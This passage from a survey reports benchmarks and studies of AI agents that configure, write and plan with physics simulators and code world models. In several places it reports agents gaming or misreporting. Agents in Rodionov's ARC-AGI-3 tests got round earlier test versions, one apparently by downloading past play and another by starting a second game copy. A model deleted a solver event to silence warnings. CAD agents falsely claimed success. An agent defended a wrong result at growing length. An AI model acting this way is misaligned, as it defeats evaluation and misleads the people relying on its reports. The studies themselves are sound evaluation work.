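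All four agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model much less capable than frontier models. A stronger model might do considerably better, so 6% is not an estimate of what the best agents can do. The comparison between agents has a weakness too, because Yin and colleagues had to adapt the three competing agents to a newer version of OpenFOAM. In the earlier tests, which used a different model and the older grading, Foam-Agent succeeded on 34% of the tutorial-based cases and 25% of the advanced ones. In this test, its solutions to 4% of the same 126 cases were accepted.

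ExtFoamBench doesn't score whether an agent ranks designs correctly, which is often what a planner needs. An agent could overstate the drag of every car body by 20%, fail every task and still get the ranking right. But if the agent builds a new case for each design, with a new mesh and perhaps a different turbulence model, the errors can differ between designs and make the ranking unreliable. It is safer to have an expert check one case and then let the agent change only the feature being compared.

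The runs are cheap. EasyFoam took about 45 minutes and $0.34 of language-model use per ExtFoamBench task, which comes to less than $6 for each accepted result. The main difficulty is finding the 6 good runs among the 72 that finished, because the user of a real simulation has no reference to compare them with.

### Structural mechanics with a supervisor

Agents have scored much higher on smaller problems with someone checking their work. *MarkovSim* tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six textbook problems in finite element analysis, including a membrane under pressure, a buckling bracket and a vibrating beam. The agent used the commercial package Abaqus and attempted each problem three times. A run passed if the requested number was within 10% of the published answer. Sixteen of the 18 runs passed, most with errors below 5%.

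Two of the six problems came from FEABench, a benchmark built around COMSOL, another commercial package. The agent passed all six runs on these two problems. Its errors were 7 to 8% for a cantilever bending under its own weight and less than 0.1% for the vibrating beam.

These scores reflect a good deal of help from a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which acted as the supervising engineer. It didn't know the published answers, but it could inspect the problem statement, the simulation model, the pictures and the scripts. Over the 18 runs it reviewed the work 134 times and asked for a correction 27 times. Every correction concerned what the problem meant, such as the direction of a load or the shape implied by a drawing, not how to use Abaqus. The bracket needed three or four corrections in each of its three runs. All three passed, but they might well have failed without the reviewer.

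In one failed run, the agent mixed up units between two steps. The error showed up only when the agent extracted the result, and the attempted repair damaged the model. In the other, the agent reported a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, confusing tension with compression. Neither the automatic software and physics checks nor the reviewer caught this error. For a material like concrete, which is much weaker in tension than in compression, it could reverse the conclusion about whether a part is safe.

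The gap between 16 in 18 and 6 in 100 doesn't show that structural mechanics is easier for agents than fluid flow. MarkovSim's problems were simpler and mostly had a single number as the answer, its model was stronger, and it had a supervisor. Some of its problems have also been in print since 1986, so the answers may have been in the model's training data.

### Choosing settings economically

A correct simulation can still waste computing time. Halving the cell width on a two-dimensional grid gives four times as many cells and often requires halving the time step too, so the run takes about eight times as much computing time. An experienced engineer therefore looks for the coarsest grid that is accurate enough.

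In *SimulCost*, Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can choose settings for existing solvers. Their main results cover 11 simulators from fluid dynamics, solid mechanics and plasma physics. In each task the model chose one setting, such as the grid resolution, while the others stayed fixed. The result had to match a reference within a stated tolerance, and the researchers counted the arithmetic operations the simulations used.

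With a single guess, the models found an adequate setting in 45 to 62% of tasks, and in 34 to 50% when the tolerance was tight. GPT-5 did best of the five models. Successful guesses used two to six times as much computing as the adequate setting that needed the least. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each, the models succeeded in 66 to 81% of tasks.

Cao and colleagues compared the ten-attempt results with a plain scan, which works through about twenty values in order and needs no intelligence at all. They define efficiency for a successful task as

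efficiency = cost of the scan / cost of the model's attempts

A score of 1 means that the model matched the scan. Most models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so on average their attempts cost 1.5 to 2.7 times as much as the scan. Some started with a coarse grid to save money and accepted a result that was still changing with resolution. Others started with an unnecessarily fine grid and then made tiny adjustments. More reasoning time didn't help GPT-5 significantly. Examples from earlier runs improved another model's first guesses but made it worse at searching, because it stayed close to the values in those examples.

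Cao and colleagues sensibly recommend having the agent call a scanning program. The carbon dioxide harness in the first section divides the work in the same way. The agent decides which setting needs attention and how accurate the answer has to be.

Wasted runs matter most for planning when there is time for only a few. If a planner can do a thousand runs and wastes half of them, the expected maximum of the random draws, by the formula in the previous section, falls only from 3.24 to 3.04. If each run takes a day and there is time for ten, wasting half lowers it from 1.54 to 1.16, and the planner may have to leave out a whole class of options. In both cases, failing to reach the required accuracy is worse than wasting runs. Even the best model, with ten attempts and feedback, failed to reach it in about a fifth of the tasks.

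### From one solver to another

A general planning tool would have to work with whatever solver the problem requires. There is little evidence that skill with one solver carries over to another, and the evidence on getting a solver to run differs from the evidence on getting the right answer from it.

The ability to get a solver running seems to carry over fairly well to other solvers. FlamePilot uses a coding agent's ordinary tools for reading, writing and searching files and running commands. Xiao and colleagues put its knowledge of each solver in separate written notes, with one set for OpenFOAM and another for DeepFlame, a combustion package derived from OpenFOAM. Yin and colleagues tested a plain coding agent with no fluid-flow instructions on 63 FoamBench cases. It completed 49 and had 23 accepted. Documentation and error messages help an agent run a solver, and most established solvers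 have both.

Older, more specialised harnesses are harder to adapt when the solver changes. Yin and colleagues had to revise the guidance, tutorial files, commands and post-processing for three of them to move from one version of OpenFOAM to another. *MarkovSim* lists the requirements for moving from Abaqus to another solver, including new notes on the physics and the software, new documentation and a new script for inspecting the model. The new solver must also have a documented scripting interface and save its model in a form the agent can query. Many solvers meet those conditions, but nobody has yet tested the harness on a second one.

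Skill at judging whether the settings are right may carry over much less from one solver to another. Cao and colleagues tested whether a model that did well on one parameter also did well on others of the same type, such as the grid resolutions of different solvers. They found no significant tendency, and concluded that training a model on simulators that need little compute probably won't prepare it for those that need a lot. With only 19 parameters in the benchmark, they could have missed a modest effect. Better written instructions did raise EasyFoam's acceptance on 57 unseen tasks from 18 to 27, but those tasks came from the same families as the practice cases.

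The tests also cover a narrow range of fields. Plasma physics is the main subject outside engineering. *MarkovSim* mentions earlier agents for molecular simulation and quantum chemistry, but none of the benchmarks above covers weather, power grids or epidemics. A city that wants an agent to run its flood model can reasonably expect help with the input files. Before the city acts on the output, someone who knows the model would need to compare a few of the agent's runs with floods the city has already measured.

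## Tests of writing a simulator and planning with it

Some situations have no ready-made solver, for example when a port buys a new type of crane that no simulator covers, or when a relief agency has to work around roads that a flood has just cut. A general planning tool would then have to write the simulator itself. Researchers have tested this with physics problems, where the agent turns a description of a phenomenon into code, and with games, where it has to work out the rules by playing.

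### Writing a physics solver from a description

WorldSolver, a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, has 168 tasks drawn from 61 computer graphics papers. The tasks cover seven areas: fluids, rigid bodies, elastic solids, cloth, rods and strands, complex materials such as sand and snow, and combinations of these. In one task a cube drops into water, and in another a row of hanging balls passes an impact from one end to the other.

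The agent writes only the solver and can't change the rest of the setup, called the scaffold. The agent has no internet access and may use general mathematics libraries but no existing physics engine. Since every agent gets the same scaffold, differences in the results come from the solvers.

The score for a task is

E × (V + P)/2

E is 1 if the solver finishes and produces a valid trajectory and video, and 0 otherwise. For V, which measures appearance, a language model judges from 20 frames of the video whether the expected events happen in order, whether objects respond to each other, whether the characteristic phenomenon appears and whether the motion is continuous. P is the average of a few numerical checks on the trajectory, usually three to five, such as whether momentum balances or whether solid objects pass through each other. The agent isn't told which physical laws the checks will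 cover.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.7% overall and Claude Opus 5 scored 46.7%. Gemini 3.7 Flash came third with 29.3%, and the other four models scored between 17% and 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol's solvers produced valid output in 82% of tasks and scored at least 60%, Jiang and colleagues' preliminary pass mark, in 41%. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 79% and 37%. For both models, about half of the solvers that produced valid output scored below 60%.

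The two leaders did well in different areas. Claude Opus 5 scored 60% on cloth but 34% on rods and strands, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36% on cloth and 60% on rods and strands. An agent's score on one kind of physics is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

A solver can do well on one half of the score while failing the other. In a wind turbine task, GPT-5.6 Sol's rotor barely moved, but the solver got a perfect physical score because the forces on a nearly motionless system balance. Its simulation of colliding billiard balls scored 99.5% for appearance and failed the momentum check completely. Because the score averages the two halves, a solver with a perfect physical score needs only 20% for appearance to pass. Some of the 41% may therefore be simulations that no engineer would accept. Neither half compares the motion with a measurement or a trusted simulation, so a solver could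 score well and still get the height of a splash wrong.

The time limits, by contrast, probably lowered the scores. Agents had 30 minutes to write a solver, which then had 10 minutes to run. The instructions also told agents to save a working version early and make at most two rounds of corrections for obvious errors. GPT-5.6 Sol took less than nine minutes per task on average, and its solvers ran for about 23 seconds. These scores are for quick drafts, and an agent with a day to test and revise would probably do better.

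GPT-5.6 Sol also judged appearance, including for its own solvers. Jiang and colleagues compared its marks with those of human experts on 231 videos and found a correlation of 0.73. On 40 videos marked by several experts, the experts' marks correlated with each other at 0.62. This suggests that the judge is reasonable in general, but doesn't show that it is neutral about its own work. Overrating the videos from its own working solvers by about five points would account for its whole lead over Claude Opus 5. The broader result doesn't depend on the judge's neutrality, since ordinary code computes the physical half and the runner-up scored almost the same.

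### When the equations are given

WorldSolver's agents have to choose the physics as well as write the code. In *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), the physics comes with the task. Each of its 645 problems states a partial differential equation, which relates a quantity's rates of change in space and time, together with the shape of the region and the conditions at its edges. The agent writes a program that solves the equation by the finite element method. If u is the program's solution and r the reference, the error is

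√( Σ(u − r)² / Σr² )

To pass, a program must keep this error within ten times that of a baseline solver or within one in a million, whichever limit is looser. It must also take no more than three times as long as the baseline.

With one attempt and no feedback, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 54.1% of the problems using DOLFINx, a Python library. With deal.II, which requires C++, the best pass rate was 32.3%. Weaker models mostly wrote programs that didn't run, while stronger models lost more of their points to inaccurate or slow programs.

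GPT-5.4's pass rate on DOLFINx rose from 46.0% to 59.8% when it had three attempts and error messages showing what had gone wrong each time. A working program skeleton to fill in helped less, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 54.1% to 56.3%, so much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from choosing a suitable numerical method rather than from the details of the library.

In *AutoPDE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which changing the numerical method reduced the error more than refining the grid. They simulated a slotted disk carried round by a rotating flow. A simple method on a coarse grid gave a relative error of 1.19. Using a finer grid took about 18 times as long and reduced the error only to 0.95, while a more suitable method on the coarse grid reduced it to 0.46. An agent that responds to every bad result by refining the grid would waste most of its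 computing time on a problem like this.

AutoPDE makes the agent write down the type of equation and the chosen method before it writes code, and revise that record when a run fails. It passed 54.5% of 191 problems, compared with 40.3% for the best rival agent. Its pass rate was the same with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, while the rivals' results varied a lot between the two models.

WorldSolver and PDEAgent-Bench used different models and pass marks, so the gap between 41% and 54% doesn't measure how hard it is to choose the physics. But the 54% figure does show that agents often fail even when given the right equations. Many of PDEAgent-Bench's problems are also tidier than real ones. The researchers picked a formula for the answer and worked backwards to the forces or heat sources that would produce it. This makes exact grading possible, but *PDEAgent-Bench* warns that such problems may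 be less complex than industrial ones.

### How planning with a code world model works

A planner can often work without simulating physics, using only a code world model, which is a program that predicts what each action would do. A language model can write this program from a description of the rules or from examples of actions and their results.

Two systems from 2024 established the approach. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had an agent build a Python program from its own experience in grid worlds and simple task-planning problems. The agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, and could edit its program to suit a new environment. GIF-MCTS, by Dainese and colleagues, works from previously recorded transitions. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*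 (2025), the language model edits the program while a Monte Carlo tree search picks the versions that best explain those transitions. This kind of search samples many branches and spends more effort on the promising ones.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness that puts the whole process in the hands of one agent. It starts by taking a few actions and recording what it saw before and after each one. It then writes a program P of the form

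(predicted o(t+1), z(t+1)) = P(z(t), o(t), a(t))

Here o(t) is what the agent observes at step t, a(t) is its action, and z(t) is the program's own memory, which holds facts no longer visible on the screen.

The harness replays the whole record through P and lists every step where the prediction differs from what happened. The agent edits the program, ideally until the list is empty, then searches for a plan inside it without using any real moves. As the agent carries out the plan, the harness compares the prediction with the actual result after every move. At the first mismatch, the harness cancels the rest of the plan, and the agent can then revise the program.

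One of the games in Zeng and colleagues' tests shows why the last check matters. The player has to rotate a symbol and carry it to a goal before running out of energy, and each refuelling station works only once. An agent without the check assumed the stations were reusable. It made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction, went back to a spent station and ran out of energy.

Replaying the record could not have prevented this mistake, because a program with reusable stations and one with single-use stations fit the record equally well until the player visits a station a second time. Two epidemic models can likewise fit the same early case counts if the outbreak has not yet reached the point where their predictions differ.

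WorldCoder handles such uncertainty optimistically. Its program has to fit the record and also let the planner expect a reward. The agent then tries the plan and learns something if the reward doesn't arrive. This is a sensible way to explore a grid world, where a wrong guess wastes a few moves. In a real emergency, the optimism would add to the bias that already comes from picking the best-scoring plan.

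The language model could also predict the next state itself instead of writing a program. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared the two approaches in a small simulated project. The planner scored 7.5 when looking three steps ahead, whether it used the true rules or a program that matched them. Simple reactive rules scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. The planner scored 0 with the language model's own predictions, but this comparison is unfair to them because cost limited the planner to looking two steps ahead and the software treated unreadable replies as "nothing happens". The difference in speed is clearer, since planning an episode took 0.03 seconds with the program and 86 seconds with the language model.

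Writing a simulator and planning with it can give a large advantage in board games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) had a language model write the rules of Connect Four as a program, then paired that program with a tree search. The combination won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing its own moves.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

The rules of Connect Four appear many times in a language model's training data. But ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games on a coloured grid, gives no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. Completing levels in fewer moves earns a higher score, and 100% corresponds to the performance of first-time human players.

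Zeng and colleagues ran Schema on the 25 public games. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, a general coding harness that also lets the model keep notes and run programs. With Schema, it completed all 183 levels in 57% of the moves the human players needed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 62.3% to 96.7%.

To find out which parts of the harness mattered, the researchers removed one part at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full harness scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with prose notes lowered the score to 58.8%, removing the search tools lowered it to 59.2%, and removing the check after each move lowered it the most, to 52.4%.

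Another set of experiments found a smaller benefit from the program. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested an agent on the same games. The agent kept a code world model, replayed the record and stopped at wrong predictions. With GPT-5.5 it solved 15 of the 25 games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) then tested the ingredients separately. One version of the agent had to keep only a written description of the game, and another also had to maintain a program.

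Across two models and two levels of reasoning effort, requiring the agent to maintain a program changed the score by −0.6, +4.1, −7.7 and −2.8 points. A version that also had to simplify the program and replay the record scored highest in all four cases, 2 to 13 points above the agent with only a written description. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made more difference, adding about 24 points on average. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a written description completed every level and scored 96%. The version with replay checks scored 99% but used more than three times as many tokens by Rodionov's weighted count.

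The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rodionov's agent with the written description could still write and run short scripts, so it may have simulated moves when that was useful and then thrown the code away. An agent therefore doesn't necessarily need a permanent simulator, but both studies found that checking predictions against what happened helps.

The public games came out before GPT-5.6 Sol, so these scores may partly reflect material about the games in its training data. Rodionov had no access to the private games. His agents had also found ways around earlier versions of the test. One appears to have downloaded a record of past play, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that didn't count. He blocked these workarounds before the runs he reports.

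The averages also hide occasional very low scores. On one game, with GPT-5.5 at high effort, the version with replay checks scored 5% while the written-description version scored 91%. This matters in an emergency, when someone using a planning agent gets one run rather than an average over 25.

Schema also reduced the number of lives lost in DiG-bench, a set of text-based games with hidden rules in which a wrong answer can lose the player a life. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games and lost 96 lives with a basic harness, compared with 19 wins and 34 lives lost with Schema.

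### Larger, hidden and random worlds

Most of these games fit on one screen. MazeBench is much larger, with 256 connected rooms containing lifts, bridges, springs and 100 gems. Schema with GPT-6 Astra played it for 36 hours. In 27,819 moves it visited 139 rooms and collected 33 gems, slightly more than the median of the 50 best human players. After 20,673 moves it had collected 30, compared with 23 for the same model in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

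The program helped the agent remember what it had learned. In an early room, the agent learned that the player slides across ice until something stops them. About 25,000 moves later, it entered another icy room, added the new layout to the program and found a 38-move route to the gem, and every move went as predicted. After about 20,000 moves, the program had 2,012 lines, while a version of the agent that kept notes in prose had written 6,133 lines. Even so, two-thirds of the gems were still missing at the end.

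When part of the situation is hidden, the planner doesn't know the current state, so it needs more than a program that predicts the next one. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) has the language model write a second program that takes what a player has seen and proposes hidden histories that could explain it, such as which cards an opponent might hold. The planner can then search for moves that do well across these possibilities. *Mind-Studio* (2026) uses partly hidden video games and compares the program's predictions several steps ahead with the real game, pixel by pixel.

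Randomness makes a simulator harder to check. In a game with fixed rules, one wrong prediction proves that the program is wrong. But if a program gives a crane a 10% chance of breaking down on any day, a breakdown tomorrow doesn't show whether that figure is right. Over 20 days, such a crane has a 13% chance of breaking down at least four times, and four is the average for a crane with a 20% daily risk. The agent needs months of data to tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. *CASSANDRA* (2026) notes that WorldCoder assumes a world without randomness. According to the same paper, two later methods that allow for it, PoE-World and OneLife, had not been tested in complex random environments.

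### Planning without a simulator

A language model can also read the rules and write out a plan directly, but for years models did this badly. PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark, presents classical planning puzzles in ordinary language. In Blocksworld, for example, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes a variant, Mystery Blocksworld, that keeps the rules but renames the objects and relations so that the model can't rely on familiar words. Early language models were unreliable even on simple puzzles, and some solved none when the names were changed.

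*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) shows how much this has changed. PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new tests had 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues also ran classical planners, which are search programs without a language model, for comparison. In the hardest version of the test, they replaced all names with random strings.

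| | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The early results therefore no longer support the claim that language models can't plan. Some of the success with random names may come from recognizing the domains, since Gemini 3.1 Pro identified four of the eight from their structure. But in the four it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with normal ones.

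The language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, did well in different domains. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Using whichever of the two did better in each domain would have solved at least 279 tasks. Scorpion Maidu also uses far less computing power, since it runs on a single processor core and usually needs only seconds for the tasks it can solve.

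Many systems combine a language model with a classical planner. The language model translates the request into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. For example, a truck can drive from Paris to London only if it is in Paris and a road connects the cities. The planner then finds the plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested this method on four sets of PlanBench tasks. GPT-5-mini solved 76.6% on average by planning directly and 91.6% with the combined method. Its scores varied widely across the sets when it planned directly but hardly at all with the combined method. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% either way.

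For a strong model on puzzles of this size, the external planner adds little to the success rate. It is still useful because a plan in PDDL can be checked automatically against the stated rules, though the check can't detect errors in the rules themselves. If the translation omits that a bridge can't carry heavy trucks, the planner may return a plan that sends them over it, and the checker will accept that plan. Researchers running a benchmark have the correct rules and can catch the error, but a relief agency would have to read the PDDL or ask someone who knows the bridge.

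### From games to real operations

In the games, agents worked out rules that nobody had told them, wrote them as code and used the code to plan. This takes much more than running a solver with a manual, and it is good evidence that the agents' abilities are general. An agent may therefore be useful even where no simulator exists.

But learning the rules took many moves. In one of Rodionov's best runs, the agent needed 7,758 actions for 183 levels, or about 42 per level, and it could restart any level it lost. A health office, by contrast, might try only one vaccination timetable in a season. It would have to learn most of the rules from records of what others did, which seldom include the action it is considering. Tests in which agents run a business for months come closer to these conditions.

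Game screens are also easy to check, because any difference between the predicted and actual screen means something is wrong. Simulated hospital admissions never match real ones exactly, so somebody has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. If the tolerance is too small, the agent keeps rewriting a good program to fit noise, and if it is too large, the agent accepts a bad one.

The method should transfer best to work made up of many small, recorded and reversible steps. A warehouse that logs every pallet could test the agent's program against last month's movements, then use it to plan the next hour. If a prediction fails, the harness stops the plan, and a pallet may end up in the wrong aisle. An evacuation can't simply stop at the first wrong prediction, because some residents will already be on the road. Planners would need a fallback for each stage before anyone leaves home.

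## Experiments on finding and repairing silent failures

An engineer who simulates an underground reservoir can't check the predictions against a screen, as the player of a puzzle game can, so most checks have to work without a known answer.

The size of a mistake doesn't reliably predict whether anyone will notice it. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a molecular simulation in which the user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds. If the agent sets it to 1 instead, the run takes longer but the result is still valid. If it sets 10, the simulation crashes at once, but if it sets 3, the run finishes with corrupted results. The paper also reports that identical prompts can lead to anything from a flawless run to a silent failure.

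### Dividing the work in carbon dioxide storage

The carbon dioxide harness mentioned in the first section was built to catch such failures. In a November 2026 study, Taverniers and colleagues at Stanford tested it with GEOS, an open-source simulator of fluid flow and deformation in rock. GEOS reads its setup from a structured text file, which can contain about 275 element types with nearly 3,000 attributes.

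The study describes four ways in which language models go wrong with such files:

- The model writes something the simulator can't accept, such as a reference to an object that doesn't exist.
- It combines parts that are each valid into a setup that is physically inconsistent or differs from the request.
- It corrects one error and damages something that already worked.
- It makes a mistake that nobody detects, because the simulation still finishes.

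The language model reads the request, writes the parts of the file that no rule covers, and proposes repairs when no prepared correction applies. Ordinary code sizes the mesh, assigns materials to regions, and does the conversions and calculations described in the first section. For example, it calculates the pressure in a rock layer from the weight of the brine above, using the density in the simulator's fluid model. The harness accepts a result only if the run finishes, the physics checks pass, and both the input and the output match the request.

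The researchers used two flow problems, one with a plume of carbon dioxide rising through rock and the other with one well injecting and another producing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each problem ten times with each of four versions of the harness, for a total of 80 attempts.

| Version of the harness | Structurally valid files (of 20) | Accepted simulations (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation or preparation rules | 5 | 0 |
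| Documentation and examples added | 20 | 0 |
| Rules that correct the file's structure added | 20 | 0 |
| Rules that calculate the physical setup added | 20 | 20 |

Documentation and examples fixed the formatting errors in the files but not the errors in the physics. Even with the structural rules, all ten plume files had the wrong initial pressure or temperature, and nine of the ten two-well files broke the requested relation between well pressure and rock pressure.

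The physical rules depend on the structural rules, even though the structural rules look useless in the table. When the researchers applied the physical rules to 20 of the saved files without the structural ones, only 9 led to accepted simulations, compared with all 20 when they applied both.

Taverniers and colleagues developed the rules on these same two problems, so the perfect score shows that ordinary code can remove the errors it was written to remove, but not how often the harness would succeed with a new request.

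### Repairs that remove the symptom

During development, GEOS gave warnings about the events in one file. Events are scheduled instructions that set what the solver does and when. The language model rewrote the whole file to remove the warnings and deleted the event that drove the solver. The simulator then exited without taking a single time step.

The harness now allows only local edits to a named part of an existing file, and it checks that the required content is still there before rerunning the simulation. In a test with three deliberately broken files, it repaired each one with a single edit. However, the researchers had chosen defects they expected the harness to be able to repair, and all three stopped the simulation with an error. The test therefore provides little evidence about repairing silent failures.

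Yin and colleagues studied repair on a larger scale with EasyFoam. When a check fails, EasyFoam finds the earliest stage that could be responsible, repairs it and redoes every later step that depended on it. They removed in turn the repair procedure and the agent's written instructions, which they call skills, and ran each version on the same 63 tasks.

| Version of EasyFoam | Finished | Accepted | Finished but not accepted |
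|---|---|---|---|
| No skills or repair | 49 | 23 (36.5%) | 26 |
| Skills, no repair | 51 | 31 (49.2%) | 20 |
| Skills, whole case retried after a failure | 57 | 32 (50.8%) | 25 |
| Skills and targeted repair | 63 | 35 (55.6%) | 28 |

Skills account for eight of the twelve additional accepted tasks and targeted repair for four. But repair also made twelve more runs finish, so the number of finished runs with an unacceptable result rose from 20 to 28. The share of finished runs with an acceptable result was 61% without repair and 56% with it. Differences this small could be due to chance. Still, repair can make matters worse for the user by fixing the error that stopped a run while leaving other errors in place.

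One successful repair was to a simulation of flow through a square bend. The user had asked for 500 iterations, with output every 100. The run stopped at iteration 145 without an error, because a tutorial file the agent had adapted contained a rule to stop once the solution had settled. The version without repair could only report the rule. The full version deleted the rule and reran the case, which then passed every check. The flow at iteration 145 may already have been close to the final flow, so the failure was mainly that the user didn't get the requested run.

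Sometimes the check is wrong. A shallow-water simulation reached its requested end time, but the harness didn't detect this because the solver had printed a space before the word "Time". The version that retries whole cases reran everything and got the same false alarm. Full EasyFoam removed the space from the solver's output before rerunning the case.

Yin and colleagues also had a language model revise the skills based on earlier runs. They kept a revision only if it improved the overall score on a separate set of tasks. After three rounds, acceptance on 57 unseen tasks rose from 31.6% to 47.4%. Most of the gain came from an increase in numerically stable runs, from 33 to 50. The share of stable runs that were acceptable stayed at about 54%, so the revisions didn't make a stable simulation more likely to be right.

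### Checks that need no known answer

A conservation check tests whether the amount of mass or energy in a system changes only by what enters and leaves. It catches leaks and many coding errors, but it misses a wrong amount that the simulation tracks consistently, such as the wrong injection rate in the first section.

Taverniers and colleagues tested this kind of gap by planting seven defects in a valid file and switching off the input checks. Four defects stopped the simulator at startup, and the physics checks on the output caught a fifth, a porosity of 1.8, which would make the rock 180% holes. The checks missed the other two. One was a negative density for solid rock, which went undetected because the output check covered only fluid density. The other gave the sealing layer above the reservoir the permeability of the storage layer, so it was no longer a seal. This error is especially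 serious for a planner who wants to know whether the gas will stay underground, but it went undetected because that permeability is normal for rock and the simulated period was too short for the difference to show up in the checks.

A conservation check can also raise a false alarm if the data are too sparse. In one of Yin and colleagues' cases, the heat flows at the top and bottom of a fluid layer differed by 1.6% when sampled every 50 seconds but by only 0.6% when sampled every second.

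**Refinement.** If a finer mesh or a shorter time step changes the answer, the original was too coarse. The change also gives a rough estimate of the error. Suppose the error is proportional to the cell width raised to the power p, and the new cells are r times as wide as the old ones. Refining then removes a share 1 − r^p of the error, so

original error ≈ change in the answer / (1 − r^p)

*AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans and runs fluid-flow studies. The agent checks its mesh by refining it by only about 5 to 10%, and a change of more than 5% in the answer triggers a closer look. If the error is proportional to the square of the cell width, making the cells 10% narrower removes just 19% of the error, so the original error could be about 26% even when the answer changes by slightly less than 5%. Halving the cell width would remove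 75% of the error, so a 5% change would imply an original error of about 7%.

Refining only the mesh can also miss errors caused by the time step. Taverniers and colleagues compared GEOS with an exact solution for a fluid-filled porous column that settles under a load. Halving the cell width reduced the largest displacement error only from 3.3% to 3.1%, but then cutting the time step to a quarter reduced it to 1.1%. Someone who refined only the mesh would have seen the answer barely change and might have concluded that it was accurate. Refinement also can't reveal wrong physics, since a finer mesh only brings the program closer to the exact solution of the equations it was given.

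**Limiting cases.** Here the user sets a parameter to a value for which the answer is known. Somasekharan and colleagues' agent wrote a program for a fluid whose viscosity ν depends on the rate g at which it is sheared:

ν = ν₀ + k g^(n−1)

When n is 1, the fluid has constant viscosity. In that case, the simulated speed at the centre of a channel was within 0.5% of the exact value. But this test would pass even if the program calculated the shear rate incorrectly, because g^0 is 1 for any positive g. Limiting cases often remove the new part of a model, so they don't test it.

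A simpler test is to change a setting and see whether the result changes. In one of the agent's studies, two runs with supposedly different settings gave exactly the same result as a third, probably because the new settings had never reached the solver. The agent left both runs out of its write-up. This test requires no knowledge of physics, but it won't catch a setting that reaches the solver with the wrong value.

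Comparing a simulation with the request is the check that catches a wrong injection rate or a run that stops early, but it can't catch errors in things the request leaves out. In an example from *MarkovSim*, the study of structural simulations, a user asks only for a model of a cube under compression. The language model immediately wrote a 193-line script, choosing the cube's size, the material and the amount of compression itself. Nothing in that script contradicts the request. MarkovSim's own harness has an agent ask about such gaps before the model is built.

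The comparison can also be too loose. The permeability check in the GEOS harness passes if at least one value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value. This can catch a unit error, but not a value assigned to the wrong layer.

Somasekharan and colleagues use a model that can read images to inspect pictures of the flow. It detected 14 of 16 planted failures that the solver-level checks had missed. In a real study of flow over a step, it also detected that the program had reported a distance with the wrong sign, and the agent did not use that number to rank the turbulence models. Pictures are good for finding a wrong shape or a missing eddy, but probably not a drag value that is 10% too high.

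These checks complement each other, but a plausible wrong number can pass them all. If the user's request contains the wrong permeability for the sealing layer, the simulation can still conserve mass, converge under refinement, behave correctly in limiting cases and match the request. Only a measurement of the rock, or someone who knows the rock, would reveal the error.

### Agents as reviewers

Agents can run these checks themselves, but they often choose weak ones. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* examined 249 runs in which an agent's program failed an independent evaluation. In 73% of them, the agent's tests covered too few conditions, and in 70% the agent relied on general consistency checks. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same mistake as the program. These percentages are rough, because language models classified the runs and the three initial judges agreed completely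 on only 104 of them.

Asking an agent to reconsider can make things worse. *False Summit and Silent Drift* describes a simulation in which a coating grown from methane filled the surface, but the amount of methane in the gas didn't noticeably change. The agent explained this with an argument about reaction speeds, and defended the result at greater length each time the user questioned it. A manual audit eventually found several errors, including one that made the coating grow about a hundred times too fast. Similarly, *PRBench* (2026), which has agents reproduce physics papers, reports that the agents almost never work backwards from a strange output to its cause.

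Requiring a measurement works better than asking for an opinion, at least in computer-aided design, where the finished part can be measured directly. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on 156 attempts at design tasks. When the agents answered in one go, they claimed success on 153 attempts, and 22 attempts were silent failures. When they had to measure the part before claiming success, silent failures fell to 5. They then claimed success on about 81% of attempts, and 96% of those claims were correct, up from 64%. A simulated reservoir is harder to check this way, because measuring the output doesn't show what it should have been.

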